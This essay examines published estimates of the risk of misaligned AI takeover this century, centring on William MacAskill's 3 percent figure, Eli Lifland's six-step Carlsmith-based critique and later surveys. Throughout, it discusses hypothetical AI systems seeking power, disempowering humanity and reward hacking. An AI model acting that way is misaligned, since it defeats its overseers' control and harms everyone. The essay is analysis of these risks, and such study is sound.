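The researcher Tom Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. Only 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied, so people with strong views about AI may have been overrepresented.

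MacAskill also gives an example of forecasters underestimating progress. In 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020, the average predicted fall was 2.6 percent a year and none was as high as 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. AI also has a history of hype, especially between 1956 and 1973, so past forecasts have erred in both directions.

These forecasts concern when AGI might arrive and do not estimate how likely it would be to take over. MacAskill gives his 3 percent figure in a single sentence of endnote 2.22 and does not derive it anywhere in the book. His arguments in chapter 4 establish at most that a takeover is possible and that AGI could arrive this century. Even Cotra's evolution comparison, which requires the most computation, implied a slightly better than even chance of having enough computing power for AGI by 2100. If AGI is that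 likely, a 3 percent risk of takeover means that AGI, once built, has at most about a 6 percent chance of taking control. MacAskill does not explain why that chance should be so low.

### Building up resources first

MacAskill prefers building up people and resources to working on AI policy that matters only if AGI comes soon, because earlier thinkers have been so wrong. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted Britain to leave coal in the ground for later generations. Mill and his colleagues greatly underestimated how much coal there was, and MacAskill thinks acting on their advice would probably have done harm by slowing the Industrial Revolution. People worried about AI might be making a similar mistake, for example by drawing attention to its power and so speeding up its development.

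He therefore favoured building a movement of careful, altruistic people who would change their minds when they learned more. He also favoured measures that look good from many points of view, such as clean energy and preventing war. He still supported some work on AI in the meantime, and told 80,000 Hours that he welcomed experiments to find out whether AI models deceive people.

This advice works best if AGI arrives late. Cotra's best guess gave about a one-in-seven chance that it would come by 2036, which may be too soon for a movement preparing to act decades later. Policy for an early AGI would be useful if that happened, and if a takeover were permanent, nobody could make up for having waited. MacAskill has since changed his priorities, and a later 80,000 Hours interview includes a section headed "Why Will now just works on AGI".

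## Was 3 percent too low, and what has MacAskill said since?

Soon after the book came out, Lifland argued in detail in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill's 3 percent was too low. He put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at 35 percent, and was 90 percent confident that the true figure should be above 3 percent. By this he meant there was a 90 percent chance that many sensible forecasters and experts would settle on a higher number if they had something like a thousand years to discuss the evidence available in 2022.

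### Six steps to 35 percent

Lifland relied most on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform people at tasks useful for gaining power, make plans and act on them, and understand the world well enough to overpower humans. He divides the path from building such systems to an existential catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's estimates cover the years to 2070, and Lifland gave his own for the years to 2100.

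| Step | Lifland's credence (percent) |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 80 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 85 |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 75 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90 |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers all of humanity | 80 |
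| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 |

The product is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.35. Lifland first published 40 percent, then found he had multiplied the numbers wrongly.

On the third step, he compared humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company and cannot judge the candidates. His main hope was that people could use weaker AI systems to work out how to align stronger ones. He thought large failures were very likely once developers had deployed one misaligned system, because they would probably deploy many with the same flaw. He gave a 20 percent chance that humanity would keep control even then, since a huge but survivable disaster might alert people to the danger, or killing everyone might be very hard.

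These inputs are judgments, and others who used the same six steps reached very different totals. Carlsmith first estimated 5 percent by 2070 and had raised this to more than 10 percent by May 2022. Two of his reviewers, the AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, gave 65 percent and at least 77 percent. Lifland said further thought could move his estimate to anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. All these figures are above 3 percent, but they may be skewed upward because people who worry about AI are more likely to study such a report closely. MacAskill had said he liked a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, which Lifland recommends for the best arguments that Carlsmith's estimate is too high.

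### How much of the gap comes from timelines?

MacAskill and Lifland disagree about whether very powerful AI will arrive this century and about what will happen if it does. Lifland gave an 80 percent chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2100. He inferred that MacAskill's figure was about 33 percent by adding MacAskill's 3 percent for AI takeover to his 30 percent for faster-than-exponential growth. This sum may count some outcomes twice, since takeover and faster-than-exponential growth could both happen.

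If 33 percent replaces 80 percent in the first step and the other five stay the same, Lifland's total falls from 35 to about 14 percent. Timelines therefore account for a factor of about 2.4 in the gap between Lifland's 35 percent and MacAskill's 3 percent, and the remaining steps account for a factor of nearly 5. With 30 percent instead of 33, the total is 13 percent and the two factors are 2.7 and 4.4. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because MacAskill did not derive his 3 percent from Carlsmith's steps. The sixth step also concerns how bad a takeover would be, which MacAskill's figure does not specify. Without that step, Lifland's estimate is 37 percent.

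MacAskill could hold his view without being very optimistic about any one step. Lowering each of Lifland's last five probabilities by 27 percent, for example from 75 to 55 percent for the difficulty of alignment, brings the 14 percent down to 3. This makes it hard to tell whether MacAskill had a specific reason for optimism or gave slightly lower probabilities than Lifland at every step.

The disagreement over timelines matters even more for stagnation, which MacAskill put at 35 percent and Lifland at 5 percent. If transformative AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving, the chance of stagnation can be at most 20 percent. Lifland thought stagnation had a one in four chance if such AI didn't arrive, while MacAskill's numbers imply about one in two. With his own timelines and Lifland's one in four, MacAskill's figure for stagnation would have been about 17 percent.

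Lifland's other reasons were less about AI. He thought that countries facing stagnation might try human cloning or genetic enhancement to get more researchers, and that economic statistics understate what the internet has done for research. He also expected stagnation to last about 600 years on average, while MacAskill's example implied more than a thousand. Overall, he thought MacAskill overrated the extinction risk from stagnation by a factor of about ten. The size of that risk affects whether people should speed up AI now. MacAskill wrote that he did not know whether doing so would be good or bad, partly because it could prevent stagnation, while Lifland thought it would be bad.

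### What other forecasters and reviewers thought

Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who also estimated AI risk in 2022. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, reported that the group gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The group put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent, which implies about a three in ten chance of takeover if such AI is developed, compared with about one in eleven on MacAskill's numbers. Lifland had expected the group to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's report, but almost all of them gave at least a 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. The group's estimate is only partly independent of Lifland's, because he took part in it and helped choose the members.

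Piper argued that people are more likely to fail to set an AI's goals than to set bad ones, but she gave no probability of her own. Her argument supports a high probability for Carlsmith's third step. It is less relevant to the fifth, since an AI with the wrong goals might cause damage without being able to take over.

In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to how MacAskill argues for working on such risks, but does not dispute the 3 percent. He thinks it is more persuasive to tell people under about fifty that misaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know than to ask them to care about the year 30,000. MacAskill's own numbers support this. MacAskill gave a 1.5 percent chance of a takeover that kills people, and if it killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 120 million. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that even someone who cared only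 about the near term should give work on extinction risk a very high priority.

### The complaint about the endnote

Lifland also complained that MacAskill had buried his estimates in the middle of an endnote, whereas Ord's book lists his in a table. Lifland at first missed that the note implied a view on AI timelines, until people who read his draft told him. He worried that readers would join the effective altruism movement because of the book and then discover that most longtermists there considered AI the biggest risk. He predicted that about a quarter of these readers would feel misled.

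MacAskill had answered similar complaints in online comments, which Lifland quotes. He said he wrote most of the book for people who think the idea of improving the long-term future is crazy. He added that ranking the ways to improve it would have taken several more books, including one on the size of the risk from AI, and that the rankings might soon have gone out of date. If he had been writing for effective altruists, he would have included many more numbers and much more about AI.

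He also cited tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which educated members of the public responded about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk, but less well to AI risk. He said many people dismissed AI risk as a preoccupation of "tech bros" or a doomsday cult. Yet he wrote that most people working on existential risk, himself included, think "the large majority of the risk comes from AI". The figures in his endnote imply the same.

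Lack of space justifies leaving out a long argument about AI, but not a table of estimates, which would have taken less than a page. The public's dislike of the subject better explains why the book says so little about AI. Lifland thought that was a poor reason, because the people most likely to do useful work would be put off if they later found that the movement had played down its main concern. One reader replied that publishing speculative numbers also does harm, and that people rely too heavily on Ord's one in six. MacAskill thanked Lifland for the criticism but said he was too busy to answer it fully, and he did not defend the 3 percent in his reply.

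### The case for lower estimates

Some forecasters thought even 3 percent was too high. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. With seven answers of zero left out, the middle 90 percent ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. MacAskill's figures imply a 1.5 percent chance of a deadly takeover, which is well inside that range. When estimates differ this much, there is little reason to trust any single one, including Lifland's.

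The philosopher David Thorstad questions how longtermists use high estimates of existential risk. According to Future Matters, his paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out a tension between believing that the risk is high and that humanity has a vast future, because a species in constant danger will probably not last long.

If every century carries the same risk of extinction, a higher estimate of that risk does not make removing this century's risk more valuable. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk per century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is five centuries' worth of value with Ord's one in six and less than two with a risk of 35 percent. Removing all of this century's risk adds exactly *v*, whatever the size of *r*.

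The tension disappears if the risk will fall close to zero once humanity gets through the next few centuries, as Ord and Shulman believe. AI gives some support to that belief, since people who had built advanced AI safely might use it to guard against later dangers. But longtermists have to defend that belief as a further claim. Thorstad's argument does not show how likely a takeover is, but it is more awkward for Ord and Lifland than for MacAskill, whose lower estimate would allow humanity about 24 centuries even if the risk never fell.

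### MacAskill's views since 2022

MacAskill has changed his mind much more clearly about AI timelines than about takeover. By early 2025 he was working on preparations for AGI at Forethought. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He also expected AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and thought this might be an underestimate.

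MacAskill had previously reasoned that any given time is unlikely to be a turning point in history, and that steady trends usually continue. From 2017 he informally compared predictions made this way with those of people who studied how a particular change works. The second group did better on the spread of COVID-19, the cost of solar power and progress in AI. He regretted not keeping a formal record, and admitted that superforecasters did not share many of his new views. He had also underestimated early research on misaligned AI. He attended seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, found them frustrating and thought they would have little effect, but the book became enormously influential.

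In the same interview, he put the existential risk from AI at "1% to 10%" and called this optimistic by the standards of people who worry about AI. The book's 3 percent lies within that range, so it is unclear whether his estimate rose. If he now gave transformative AI a 90 percent chance of arriving this century and still thought that one in eleven such cases would end in takeover, his estimate would be about 8 percent, also within the range. He said that his probabilities for extinction and for lock-in this century were "much higher than they were in the past", but he did not give the new figures.

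He explained his position further after Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt to its development. MacAskill wrote a short, critical review. Buck Shlegeris and Rob Bensinger, who both work on AI safety, then disagreed about what he believed. Bensinger had thought he was broadly content with how AI companies were behaving. Shlegeris thought MacAskill found the situation frightening and would put the risk of takeover at "maybe 5%".

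MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He called the risk of takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and repeated that his own estimate was 1 to 10 percent. He thinks reasonable people share the view that the risk falls within the wider range, which includes Lifland's 35 percent. He had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked alarm, and said the current situation was crazy. Piper had made much the same complaint about the book in 2022, writing that most longtermists are scared and that MacAskill did not seem to be.

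His reply also gives the clearest reason for his relative optimism. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, he expects three to five years of progress at current rates to happen in one year, while some others expect ten years' worth or more. A slower acceleration would give people more time to notice and correct misaligned systems. He thought this difference in forecasts might explain much of the gap between his estimate and that of Shulman, who is more worried. But he gave the much faster acceleration a 10 to 20 percent chance and said he could easily change his mind.

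MacAskill favours reducing the risk in many ways at once, including technical research, regulation and slowing AI down when it begins to improve itself. He argues that short delays are the most useful. On his assumptions, stretching the period of self-improvement from six months to a year would help at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He leaned towards thinking faster progress in 2025 was mildly good, because society would become aware of the risk sooner and a shortage of computing power would limit the later acceleration. This view is still close to the one Lifland had criticised.

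He worried that calls for a total halt would make people give up. He had once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. The person took the risk seriously but assumed "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they thought would never happen, and was annoyed by the suggestion.

MacAskill also thinks his other priorities do not depend on a low estimate of takeover risk. He imagines someone who expects a 90 percent chance of takeover, and who thinks other problems will halve the value of any future that avoids it. The expected value of the future is then 5 percent of what it could be. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise this to 50 percent, and halving both that risk and the loss from other problems would raise it to 41 percent. Since halving two problems is probably easier than completely solving one, he argues that even this person should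 work on both.

According to Wiblin's summary of the February 2026 interview, MacAskill argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. He does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the risk of AI takeover than the 1 to 10 percent he gave in 2025.

### Estimates from 2026

Other people who work on these risks give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Nobody gave less than 5 percent, which is more than MacAskill's 2022 figures for takeover and the end of civilisation combined. The organisers invited people who already thought the dangers deserved attention, so the results do not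 represent AI researchers generally. The question also covered all causes, and some respondents said losing power need not make the future bad.

Even so, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while as a group they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. So their priorities had moved towards MacAskill's, though they estimated the risk to be much higher than he did.

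Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. When Lifland criticised MacAskill's timelines in 2022, he gave transformative AI a 10 to 15 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Some researchers now expect it much sooner. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development.

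The evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. Some people at the February meeting thought developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour of recent models, while others thought the models were still misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. Christiano expects that stopping models from "reward hacking", or scoring well without doing what their developers wanted, will help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current method is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), which is five times the top of MacAskill's range.
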